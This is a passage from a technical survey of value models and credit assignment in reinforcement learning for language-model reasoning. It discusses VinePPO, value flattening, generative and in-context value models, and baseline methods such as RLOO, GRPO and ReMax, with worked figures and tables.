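*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which presents a method for training models to use tools, credits each segment with the difference between two predictions. It computes explained variance on held-out answers, which guards against memorization, and argues that high explained variance makes the sign of that difference reliable. But the value model that only separates easy prompts from hard ones has an explained variance of 0.64 and would give every segment zero credit.

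Explained variance (EV) is better for detecting a bad value model than for confirming a good one. At $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the advantages equals $(1 - \text{EV})$ times the variance of the rewards, so a negative EV means that the value model adds noise. *EVPO* (2026) confirmed the effect by adding random noise to the predictions of a converged value model. The policy did worse as the noise increased and collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached 10, in a task where values averaged about 0.5. A high EV does not rule out failure. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one variant of PPO had an EV above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had already collapsed.

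### What VinePPO found

*VinePPO* (ICML 2025) compared value predictions with sampled continuations in carefully tuned PPO runs. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Both models had already been trained on worked solutions, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. The reference value at each reasoning step was the average reward over 256 continuations sampled from that step.

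Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign of a well-trained value model. They computed it against the reference values rather than observed rewards, so it isn't comparable with the figure in most training logs. The other measurements, given here for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, were much worse.

| Measurement | PPO's value model | Average of nine continuations |
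|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 0.05 of the reference | Low at first, rising to about 65% | 70 to 90% throughout |
| Picking the best of five possible next steps | Near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training | High accuracy throughout |
| Error later in the answer | Grows | Shrinks |

The value model often predicted high values for prefixes that almost always led to failure, and low values for prefixes that almost always led to success. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the model memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and could not generalise to the more varied later ones.

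A value model can have high explained variance and still rank steps poorly. If the reference values have a standard deviation of 0.35, an explained variance of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 0.16. Most steps in these solutions changed the chance of success by much less than that, so the error can hide nearly all the differences between steps.

The 0.05 criterion favors the sampled estimates. Nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, so the estimate is never within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, but it is always exact when the true value is 0 or 1. The 70 to 90 percent must therefore come mostly from prefixes whose outcome is nearly certain. The reference also has sampling error, so at a true value of 0.5, even a perfect value model would land within 0.05 of the reference only about 89 percent of the time.

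The best-of-five test is stronger evidence against the value model, because it compares steps from the same prefix, so the model can't do well just by judging how hard the problem is. Some sets of five must contain steps too close in value for 256 continuations to separate, but that doesn't explain why estimates from nine continuations did so much better than the value model.

### Replacing the value model with nine continuations

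VinePPO, the method, uses such estimates during training in place of a value model:

1. Sample eight answers to each question and split them into steps at line breaks and punctuation, without cutting through a formula.
2. From the start of each step, sample nine continuations from the current policy and average their rewards.
3. Give every token in a step the same advantage, which is the estimate at the start of the next step minus the estimate at the start of this one. For the last step, the observed reward takes the place of the later estimate.
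4. Update the policy with PPO on the original answers only, and discard the continuations.

The advantages are unbiased for any number of continuations, because the estimate after the step is correct on average and the estimate before it acts as a baseline. More continuations reduce the noise. When the success rates before and after the step are both near 0.5, the standard deviation of the step's advantage is about 0.71 with one continuation, 0.41 with three and 0.24 with nine. For comparison, the final reward minus an exact baseline has a standard deviation of 0.5.

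In one example, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$. The policy sets out to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and the steps after it get zero because the solution has already failed. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that neither is a real mistake or insight. A single value estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance would produce the same pattern.

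VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods compared on both datasets with both models, and the gap was wider on MATH. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, where value errors cannot bias the average gradient, so most of the gain probably came from less noise. Consistent with this, RhoMath's accuracy rose as the number of continuations $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9. Nine continuations also gave the fastest progress per hour, although each training step took longer.

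| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9x | 2.8x |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0x | 1.51x |

For the larger model these figures agree, since 2.8 times fewer steps, each taking 1.87 times as long, gives a speedup of 1.5 times. For the smaller model they give about 1.9 times, not 3.0, unless the steps up to that point were much faster than average, though VinePPO saves time by either figure.

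### Longer answers and newer models

The number of tokens needed for continuations rises steeply with answer length. For an answer of $L$ tokens in $n$ steps, sampling $K$ continuations per step adds about $KnL/2$ tokens, because each continuation is on average half as long as the answer. A MATH solution has about eight steps, so nine continuations per step generate about 36 times as many tokens as the answer itself. This is practical when answers are a few hundred tokens long.

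If steps stay the same length, however, longer answers have more steps, and the number of extra tokens grows with the square of $L$. A 10,000-token answer with 50-token steps needs about 9 million extra tokens. At the 30,000 tokens per second that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured on eight H100 GPUs, a batch of 512 such answers would take about 43 hours. A one-off test is still feasible. Sampling 256 continuations from each of 300 prefixes, with an average length of 5,000 tokens per continuation, would take under four hours.

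*Trust the Critic More* (2026) stops any continuation that reaches 10,000 new tokens and uses the value model's prediction at that point. For answers that finish sooner, it uses the actual reward. The average of these values over a group differed from the group's mean final reward by 0.065, compared with 0.211 for the value model's prediction at the original prefix. Some of this agreement is automatic, because finished answers contribute the same reward to both averages. This method also relies on the value model being tested, so it can't reveal errors the model still makes at the later position.

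For agents, the tester must restore the environment as well as the text, and each action takes time. *ProAct* (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per step with a 4-billion-parameter model, so it switched to continuations from a random policy. That policy could play over 1,000 games of the puzzle 2048 in under 3 seconds. However, its continuations give the value of a state under the random policy, so they can't verify predictions about the language model.

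The policies in *VinePPO* are also old by now, and its value models had none of the later improvements, such as separate pretraining. In more recent tests, though, ordinary PPO value models still rank prefixes poorly. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared prefixes of the same prompt at the same stage of reasoning. At the last position tested, PPO's value model ordered 78 percent of pairs correctly but scored only about 15 percent at picking the best prefix, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Poor ranking is not inevitable, since a value model with access to extra information ordered about 94 percent of pairs correctly and scored about 50 percent at picking the best prefix.

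A value model can also be accurate at the end of an answer without identifying the step that went wrong. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the value prediction at the last token as a measure of confidence. On very hard maths problems, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. Within the answers, however, the prediction fell at a contradiction rather than at the earlier error that caused it. Part of this behavior may be correct, because the true value hardly falls at an error that the policy usually notices and repairs. Wu and colleagues did not check this by sampling continuations from these points.

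A value model that ranks poorly can still be useful, because even a rough baseline for each prompt can reduce noise. This may help explain PPO's lead at small batch sizes in the runs of Wei and colleagues.

### Segments instead of steps

Sampling continuations at fewer points takes less compute. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose points where the value is likely to change. When the policy gives every token in a passage a probability close to 1, nearly all continuations would have contained the same passage, so the value can barely change across it. Their method for short answers, SPO-chain, marks each token whose probability is below 0.9 and ends a segment after every five marked tokens. It samples nine continuations at each segment boundary, as VinePPO does at each step, and gives the segment's advantage only to the marked tokens.

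With RhoMath on GSM8K, SPO-chain reached 56.7 percent accuracy and GRPO reached 45.7 percent. SPO-chain also beat VinePPO and spent less time on generation. Ending a segment after every two marked tokens was only slightly better than ending one after every five, but ending one after every 100 was much worse. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain performed about as well as VinePPO with far fewer test points.

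Much of the gain over GRPO may not come from sampled values. When Guo and colleagues also restricted GRPO's updates to the marked tokens, its accuracy rose to 53.6 percent, closing 7.9 of the 11 points between it and SPO-chain. SPO-chain without the restriction still scored 55.0 percent, so sampled values and the restriction each provide much of the same gain.

For longer answers, SPO-tree also trains on the continuations. It samples six opening segments for each question, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each of the resulting 36 prefixes. A segment's value is the average reward of all the endings below it, and its advantage is that value minus the average for the six segments that share its starting point. With 600-token segments and a 2,048-token limit, the tree needs at most 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate answers. The estimates are uneven because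 an opening segment's value averages 36 rewards, while a final segment's value is a single reward.

The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained with limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

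SPO-tree's advantage over GRPO nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its answer, which suggests that SPO-tree mainly taught it to reach the answer in fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the two methods tied at both 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of these runs because they considered it impractical for long answers, and they list longer contexts and RLHF as future work.

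### When a reward model gives the score

The same test works for RLHF if the reward model scores each continuation together with its prompt and prefix. If the value model was trained to predict the score minus a per-token KL penalty, the tester must also run the reference model on each continuation and subtract the penalties for its tokens. Otherwise the value model's predictions will look too low, especially for short prefixes.

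Preference scores have no fixed range, so the tester has to measure their spread before deciding how many continuations to sample. If scores from one prefix have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the average of $K$ scores is $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, and detecting a change of $d$ takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/d^2$ continuations per prefix. A change of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 percent chance that a labeler prefers the better answer. With $\sigma = 1$, detecting that change takes about 63 continuations per prefix, and detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 1,570. A few extreme scores can distort the average, so the tester has to check the spread at each checkpoint, particularly once the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

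Sampling continuations takes less compute when replies are short. Testing five prefixes in each of 100 answers with 64 continuations per prefix takes 32,000 samples, about as many as InstructGPT used in 63 training batches. As in mathematics, explained variance needs careful interpretation, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. Comparing several next sentences from the same prefix avoids that problem. Even a perfect result would show only that the value model predicts the reward model's score, not that people would prefer the answers.

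## Why predictions go flat within an answer, and value models built to avoid it

Value models often learn which problems are hard but fail to detect where an answer goes wrong. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on maths problems with a 0-or-1 reward, then compared the value model's predictions for partial answers with Monte Carlo values, the average reward of continuations sampled from those partial answers. The Monte Carlo value often jumped between one tested prefix and the next, while the prediction barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

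Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model. One example answer includes the false claim that $x = 0$ is the only solution to an equation. The success rate of sampled continuations is 0.99 lower after the claim than before it, but the value model's prediction rises by 0.04. Over the run, the share of changes in success rate whose direction the value model predicted correctly fell from 50.3 to 45.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

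Researchers have offered three explanations for why predictions go flat within an answer. The loss may train the value model to predict the same number for thousands of nearly identical prefixes, a single pass through the network may be too little computation, or the model may lack information about the problem and the policy.

### One target for every token

With a terminal reward and value targets at $\lambda = 1$, every prefix of an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. Write $m$ for the average of the predictions $\hat V_t$ over the answer. Since $R - \hat V_t = (R - m) - (\hat V_t - m)$, and the deviations $\hat V_t - m$ sum to zero, the mean squared error over the answer's tokens splits into two parts:

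$$\mathrm{mean}_t\big[(R-\hat V_t)^2\big] = (R-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t\big[\hat V_t\big]$$

The first part measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, which is zero when they are all the same. Li and colleagues call this second part an implicit variance penalty and identify it as one cause of flattening.

The penalty cannot be the whole cause, because the true value still minimises the expected loss. For a given state $s$, the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ is

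$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(v-V(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

which is smallest at $v = V(s)$. Suppose a policy has a 50 percent chance of success until one decisive step, which changes the chance to either 90 or 10 percent. Take one prediction before the step and one after it. Predicting 0.5 both times gives an average loss of 0.25 and no variance penalty. The exact predictions incur a penalty of 0.04 but lower the fit term from 0.25 to 0.13, for a total of 0.17. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the value model would learn the jump.

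The effect must therefore come from limited data and imperfect optimisation. On a fixed set of answers, a model gets the lowest possible loss by memorising each answer's outcome and predicting it at every token, which makes its predictions flat. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the same prefix rarely appears with different outcomes. To learn that a certain kind of step lowers the chance of success, the model has to compare many different answers.

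Two of Li and colleagues' results fit this account. During PPO training, the value model got better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, while the share of variation in its predictions that occurred within answers shrank. They also trained value models on FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. When they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. Enlarging the maze doesn't change the form of the loss, but it leaves less data for each cell.

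### Neighbouring prefixes and sparse training

Optimisation makes this harder because neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token. If the value model's last layer multiplies an internal representation $h_t$ by weights $w$, the gradient for those weights at token $t$ is

$$2\,\big(\hat V(s_t)-R\big)\,h_t$$

Neighbouring tokens in an answer have nearly identical representations, and their prediction errors usually have the same sign because they share a target. If two tokens' representation vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, an update that raises the prediction at one token by 0.10 raises it at the other by 0.099. Thousands of such updates move the whole answer's predictions up or down together and do little to separate them. Li and colleagues found that gradients within an answer stayed similar throughout training, and were less similar for tokens farther apart.

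Their remedy, sparse proximal policy optimization, applies the value loss at only three positions in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95 percent. The value model still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update does not change. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and six tests of other reasoning.

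| Method | 4B, maths | 4B, other | 8B, maths | 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.95 | 19.26 | 23.58 | 38.21 |
| PPO | 37.60 | 51.95 | 48.50 | 64.38 |
| GRPO | 39.26 | 56.44 | 47.91 | 64.91 |
| PPO with sparse value loss | 45.57 | 59.28 | 50.51 | 66.37 |

The gain over PPO on maths was 8.0 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. The value model's errors in how its predictions rose and fell also shrank, by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three trained positions. That comparison leaves out the untrained positions in between. Each value model was also tested on its own policy's answers, so differences between the policies may explain part of the reduction.

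The choice of positions matters more than their number. Moving them to 20, 50 and 80 percent of the way through the answer gave 44.65 on maths with the 4B model, but three random positions gave 36.59, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Neither proposed cause easily explains the result with random positions, because three random positions out of thousands also limit the variance penalty to three predictions and are usually far apart. But if the positions are uniformly random, their loss equals, on average, the loss over all tokens, so training on it should produce much the same predictions with more noise.

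A fixed schedule changes the average loss because it never trains on the start of an answer, where the outcome is usually most uncertain and the targets are noisiest. That may explain part of the gain. Training on late positions also helped. For the 4B model, adding the position 95 percent of the way through the answer raised accuracy from 44.10 to 45.57 and cut the repetition rate from 18.3 to 1.1 percent. Using three to eight positions gave higher training rewards than using 16 or 64, though repeated runs varied noticeably.

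### Predicting changes instead of levels

Tracking-value PPO (TPPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, trains on every token but builds the predictions differently. For a 0-or-1 reward, Bayes' rule gives the effect of one token on the odds of success:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The last factor compares how often the policy writes this token in answers that go on to succeed and in answers that go on to fail. When we take logarithms, each token adds a number to the log-odds. In the earlier four-step answer, the useful substitution raised the value from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 1.39. The algebra slip lowered it from 0.8 to 0.4, which subtracts 1.79.

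TPPO's value model outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total to a probability. It learns from the final reward through a cross-entropy loss, with no extra labels or continuations. Each number affects every later prediction, so its gradient combines the errors from that token to the end of the answer.

On the same seven maths benchmarks, with eight answers per prompt, TPPO scored 41.6 with a 4B model and 45.9 with an 8B model. PPO scored 34.6 and 37.5, and GRPO scored 35.4 and 38.5. With one answer per prompt, the 8B model scored 7.5 points higher with TPPO than with PPO. A standard value model with the cross-entropy loss did better than plain PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

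The PPO baseline in the TPPO comparison may have been weak. Li and colleagues started from the same 8B model and reached 48.5 on these benchmarks with ordinary PPO, higher than TPPO's score. They trained on different problems, so the results are not directly comparable, but the 11-point gap between the two PPO baselines is larger than the gain from TPPO.

The evidence that TPPO tracks changes in value is only modest. With the policy frozen, it predicted the right direction for 52.7 percent of changes, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard value model trained with the same loss. Among changes larger than their estimated sampling error, the figures were 53.9 and 51.1 percent. The standard model did equally poorly with squared error, so replacing squared error is not enough to prevent flat predictions. When the policy and value model were trained together, TPPO's lead over PPO grew to between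 4 and 7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO got the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often at the last four checkpoints. This is weak evidence about tracking, because at $\lambda = 1$ any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a correct answer a positive advantage and a wrong answer a negative one. The reference advantage has the same sign unless every sampled continuation gets the same reward as the original answer, in which case it is exactly zero and the metric counts a mismatch.

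PPO's policy apparently produced more prefixes with such a settled outcome. At those four checkpoints, the share of intervals in which the Monte Carlo value changed was 14 to 20 percentage points lower for PPO than for TPPO, a difference almost the same as the reported gain. PPO's predictions could also fall outside the 0-to-1 range and reverse the sign. Bounding the outputs fixes this without changing how the model tracks value.

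The learned increments were small too, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. At that size, the drop of 1.79 in the example would take roughly 850 tokens, so TPPO may follow gradual trends better than sudden mistakes. The log-odds formula also requires a 0-or-1 reward, so preference scores would need a different version.

### Too little computation for each prediction

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that a standard value model may be unable to represent the true value, however well it trains. Their argument comes from complexity theory:

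1. A standard value model passes the prefix through a fixed number of layers and outputs a number.
2. Networks of this kind, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve.
3. The class P contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including problems that seem to need a long series of dependent steps. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰.
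4. Earlier work constructed decision problems whose optimal values are as hard to compute as any problem in P. If the belief about P is right, no fixed-depth network can represent those values for inputs of every length.
5. A language model that writes out intermediate reasoning can perform more steps in sequence, and with enough reasoning it can solve any problem in P.

This worst-case result shows that some decision problems have values that a one-pass network cannot compute exactly, but it doesn't show that unfinished maths answers are among them. It also doesn't rule out a one-pass value model with an average error of 0.05, which could still be useful. The result doesn't apply to a fixed maximum length, where a network with more layers may do better. The constructed problems concern the optimal policy's value, whereas PPO needs the current policy's. The theory also allows the reasoning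 to grow with the input, while Shan and colleagues' value model writes at most 1,024 tokens.

Their experiment on model size gives more direct evidence. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained standard value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on maths problems. They tuned the learning rate and training length for each size and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 answers, and they sampled 16 continuations of each prefix. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and the error varied widely between seeds at every size.

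That variation weakens the complexity explanation. If the network couldn't represent the target, runs with different seeds should have similar errors. Large differences between seeds suggest that optimisation also limits accuracy. The lack of benefit from larger models also conflicts with earlier findings. Larger value models led to better policies in the AsyPPO experiments, and Huang and colleagues found that larger ones were better at picking the preferred answer in preference data.

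### A value model that reasons first

Shan and colleagues built a generative value model that reasons in writing instead of outputting only a number. For each segment of about 120 tokens, it reads the problem and the partial answer, writes an analysis of about 300 tokens, and ends with an integer from 0 to 10, which the trainer divides by 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a correct prediction depends on how capable the policy is.

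Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, which gives it a stable format and length.
2. With the policy frozen, reinforcement learning rewards each prediction $\hat v$ with $1-(R-\hat v)^2$. The best prediction on average is again the true value.
3. The value model and the policy train together.

The second stage supplies most of the accuracy. The trained 8B model reached a mean squared error of 0.051, and skipping the imitation stage raised it only to 0.056. GPT-5, given the same prompt, had an error of 0.129. It can judge mathematics well, but it can't accurately predict how often this particular policy would recover from a mistake.

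The generative value models had lower errors than standard ones at every size, improved with size and varied less between seeds. On problems like those in training, their error was 0.053, against 0.067 for a standard model. The relative improvement was larger on less familiar material: 53 percent on AIME 2024 and 49 percent on GPQA.

A ranking test is more relevant to flattening. The value model had to pick the best of several candidate segments, and the reference choice was based on 32 continuations of each candidate.

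| Candidates | Guessing | Standard value model | Generative value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative model ranked candidates clearly better, although it still missed the best of eight two times in three. The effect on the policy was small. After 200 training steps on automatically checked maths, the policy trained with the generative model averaged 51.90 over six benchmarks, compared with 50.39 for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained standard value model, and 50.22 for GRPO. Two more VC-PPO runs scored 51.23 and 50.93, so the generative method led the best of the three by 0.67 points. It had only one run, and its lead came mainly from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small problem sets.

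For every 120 tokens of an answer, the value model processes those tokens and generates about 300 more, so it handles 3.5 tokens per answer token. At $8N$ operations per token, that is $28N$. Adding $10N$ for the policy gives $38N$, compared with $18N$ for PPO and $10N$ for GRPO. Each step therefore takes about 2.1 times the computation of PPO and 3.8 times that of GRPO. This assumes the software processes the shared prefix only once, not again for every segment. Scoring five segments per answer instead of about 33 would bring the computation close to PPO's but make the credit coarser.

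### Showing the value model other answers

The third explanation is that a prefix alone gives the value model too little information to infer what counts as a correct answer and how the policy tends to continue. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides this information by putting other answers to the same problem in the value model's context, each labelled with its reward. The average of those rewards estimates the value of the prompt, and the model can compare the current answer's steps with steps in answers that succeeded or failed.

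The policy never sees this extra information $\mathcal{I}$. As with other hidden inputs, the gradient remains unbiased at $\lambda = 1$ if

$$\mathcal{I} \perp a_t \mid s_t$$

meaning that, once the prefix is known, $\mathcal{I}$ doesn't help predict which token the policy chose next. The average of the product then separates into two factors, and the second is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_t,\mathcal{I})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_t,\mathcal{I})\mid s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\big] = 0$$

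A reference solution meets this condition, and so do other answers that the policy sampled independently and their rewards. The current answer's reward, its later tokens and a grader's comments on it violate it. A value model that is given the answer's reward can predict it at every token, which makes every advantage zero.

Filtering can break the condition unnoticed. Many trainers discard groups of answers that all earned the same reward. If three answers in a remaining group of four failed, the fourth must have succeeded. A value model trained on such groups can learn to predict 1 for the fourth answer, which removes the learning signal from the rare success that the policy most needs. Training the value model before filtering keeps it from learning this shortcut.

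Manvi and colleagues tested the method on maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 32 answers per problem. Compared with a value model without context, the squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of answers, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. Each doubling of the number of answers in context lowered the prediction loss by about 10 percent. The test was small, with nine prefixes from each of 16 answers and eight continuations per prefix. The baseline was also poor, since its error of 0.29 in the middle was above 0.25, the highest error that always predicting 0.5 could give.

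They then trained the policy on 1,024 answers, with the value model fixed throughout.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO with other answers in context, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
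| PPO with other answers in context, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$, a flat value model gives the policy almost no training signal. In this setting, the ordinary value model gave little or no improvement, while the in-context one gave the best results by a wide margin. This is the strongest sign in these studies that predictions within an answer can be good enough to replace the observed reward.

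Manvi and colleagues attribute the small benefit at $\lambda = 0.99$ to reliance on the observed reward. But at this setting the final reward hardly reaches tokens far from the end, so in long answers both settings depend mainly on the value model. The difference may instead arise because $\lambda = 0.99$ adds the prediction changes of the next hundred or so tokens to each token's own signal, which makes that signal noisier.

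The figure of 1,024 training answers also understates how much sampling was needed, because each answer came from a group of 32. A context of 31 answers with 8,000 tokens each would be about 250,000 tokens long. Manvi and colleagues list memory use as a limitation, along with their use of a single small model and a fixed value model. In a longer run, a value model would need fresh answers in its context as the policy changed.

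### Reference answers and other hidden inputs

*Le Critique* tested hidden information in full training runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The value model received the correct answer for Reasoning Gym puzzles, the completed grid for Sudoku, and three other answers with their rewards for CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's inputs or outputs. In all three cases, the policy earned higher rewards than with an ordinary value model or a group baseline. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the benefit came entirely from less noise.

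The improvement was largest in Sudoku. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary value model has to determine whether it can still be completed correctly, which means solving much of the puzzle. A value model that sees the solution only has to compare two grids. Explained variance also rose most in Sudoku, and it rose least in the Reasoning Gym runs with eight answers per prompt, where reward improved least.

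A cheaper method from the same paper, TETHER, uses only the other answers' rewards. Its baseline is

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,\hat V(s_t)$$

where $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is their average. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and the trainer adjusts it after each batch to whatever would have predicted the rewards best. Only later batches use the new weight, because fitting it to the batch it then scores would let an answer's own reward into its baseline. TETHER did better than an ordinary value model on all four tasks tested. It did better than the group baseline on two, matched it on CodeIO and fell short on Sudoku. It doesn't require a 0-or-1 reward, so a trainer could use it with preference scores.

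In most of these cases, the extra input supplies facts that a better value model could have calculated or learned from more data. Qi and colleagues point out that the problem already determines its reference answer, so showing the answer to the value model doesn't change the ideal prediction. Other sampled answers don't change it either, because the true value depends only on the prefix and the current policy.

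The input adds information only when something relevant is hidden from the policy, such as the opponent's cards in a game. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such settings the value model can use any signal that depends on the hidden state without biasing the gradient. In the paper's experiments, a few well-chosen signals worked at least as well as the full hidden state.

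Qi and colleagues got mixed results from adding reference answers and grading criteria, so more input does not always help the policy. In their larger maths runs, full solutions gave a modest gain even though only 7,300 of the 40,300 problems had one.

### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations can apply to the same value model. If it makes one pass and is trained on one ending per prefix, it may have noisy targets, too little computation and too little information about the policy. A remedy for one problem can also make up for another. For example, giving the value model a solved Sudoku grid removes the need for a long calculation.

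The in-context value model was trained on the same final reward at every token, yet its errors within answers were much smaller, so using one target for every token does not by itself make predictions flat. The reason for the generative model's advantage is less clear, because it also trained on far fewer positions than the standard model and kept its original text output. Comparing it with a model that writes a score without reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes.

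A more decisive experiment would freeze the policy and train a standard value model on Monte Carlo values instead of single rewards. This would remove most of the noise from the targets and give neighbouring prefixes different targets when their values differ. The training set would have to be too large for the model to memorise, and the test should compare possible next steps from the same prefix, so that the model can't do well just by recognising hard problems.

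| Result with accurate targets | Most likely cause of flattening |
|---|---|
| The standard model tracks jumps in answers to new problems | Noisy targets and optimisation |
| It tracks them only when it also sees other answers | Too little knowledge of the policy |
| It fails with or without them, but a model that reasons first succeeds | Too little computation |

Such an experiment is feasible. Wang and colleagues sampled 5.9 million continuations just to evaluate their value models, enough for 128 at each of 46,000 prefixes.

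Manvi and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They trained value models on low-noise targets and compared the predictions on new answers with those of their in-context model. The correlation was 0.57 without extra input and 0.70 with the reference answer as input, which suggests that noisy targets are not the only problem. However, they compared the predictions with another model's, not with sampled continuations. It is also puzzling that a model given the answer's own reward reached zero training loss but its predictions had no correlation with the in-context model's. This shouldn't happen if, as they state, all the models had the same targets.

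## Training without a value model, and when that is the better choice

A value model whose predictions stay flat within an answer helps the policy little more than a plain average of rewards would. RLOO, GRPO and ReMax don't need a value model because they take their baselines directly from the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. This saves memory and computation, as well as the work of pretraining and tuning a second network, but every token in an answer gets the same credit.

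### Three baselines from sampled answers

Suppose the policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt $x$, and they earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient is exactly unbiased. GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

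$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

ReMax needs only one sampled answer $y$. It also generates a greedy answer $y^{g}$, which takes the most probable token at every position, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline:

$$A = R(x,y)-R(x,y^{g})$$

The prompt and the policy fully determine the greedy answer, so this baseline doesn't bias the gradient either. The policy doesn't train on the greedy answer.

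The table gives the advantages for four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") is a variant that leaves out the division.

| Method | Baseline | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1/3 for right answers, 2/3 for wrong ones | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 0.5, then division by 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| ReMax, greedy answer right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
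| ReMax, greedy answer wrong | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Lambert shows that multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by $k/(k-1)$ gives the RLOO advantage. Here the factor is 4/3, which turns 0.5 into 0.67. Including an answer's own reward in the mean therefore shortens the average gradient but doesn't change its direction.

The baselines differ in how much noise they leave. For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate $p$ and $k$ sampled answers per prompt, the mean square of the RLOO advantage is $p(1-p)\,k/(k-1)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.50 with two answers, 0.33 with four and 0.27 with 16, compared with 0.25 for an exact baseline. ReMax also gives 0.50 at that success rate. At $p = 0.9$ ReMax gives 0.10 if the greedy answer is right, close to the minimum of 0.09, but 0.90 if the greedy answer is wrong. ReMax works best when the greedy answer's reward is typical of the policy's other answers.

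### Dividing by the standard deviation

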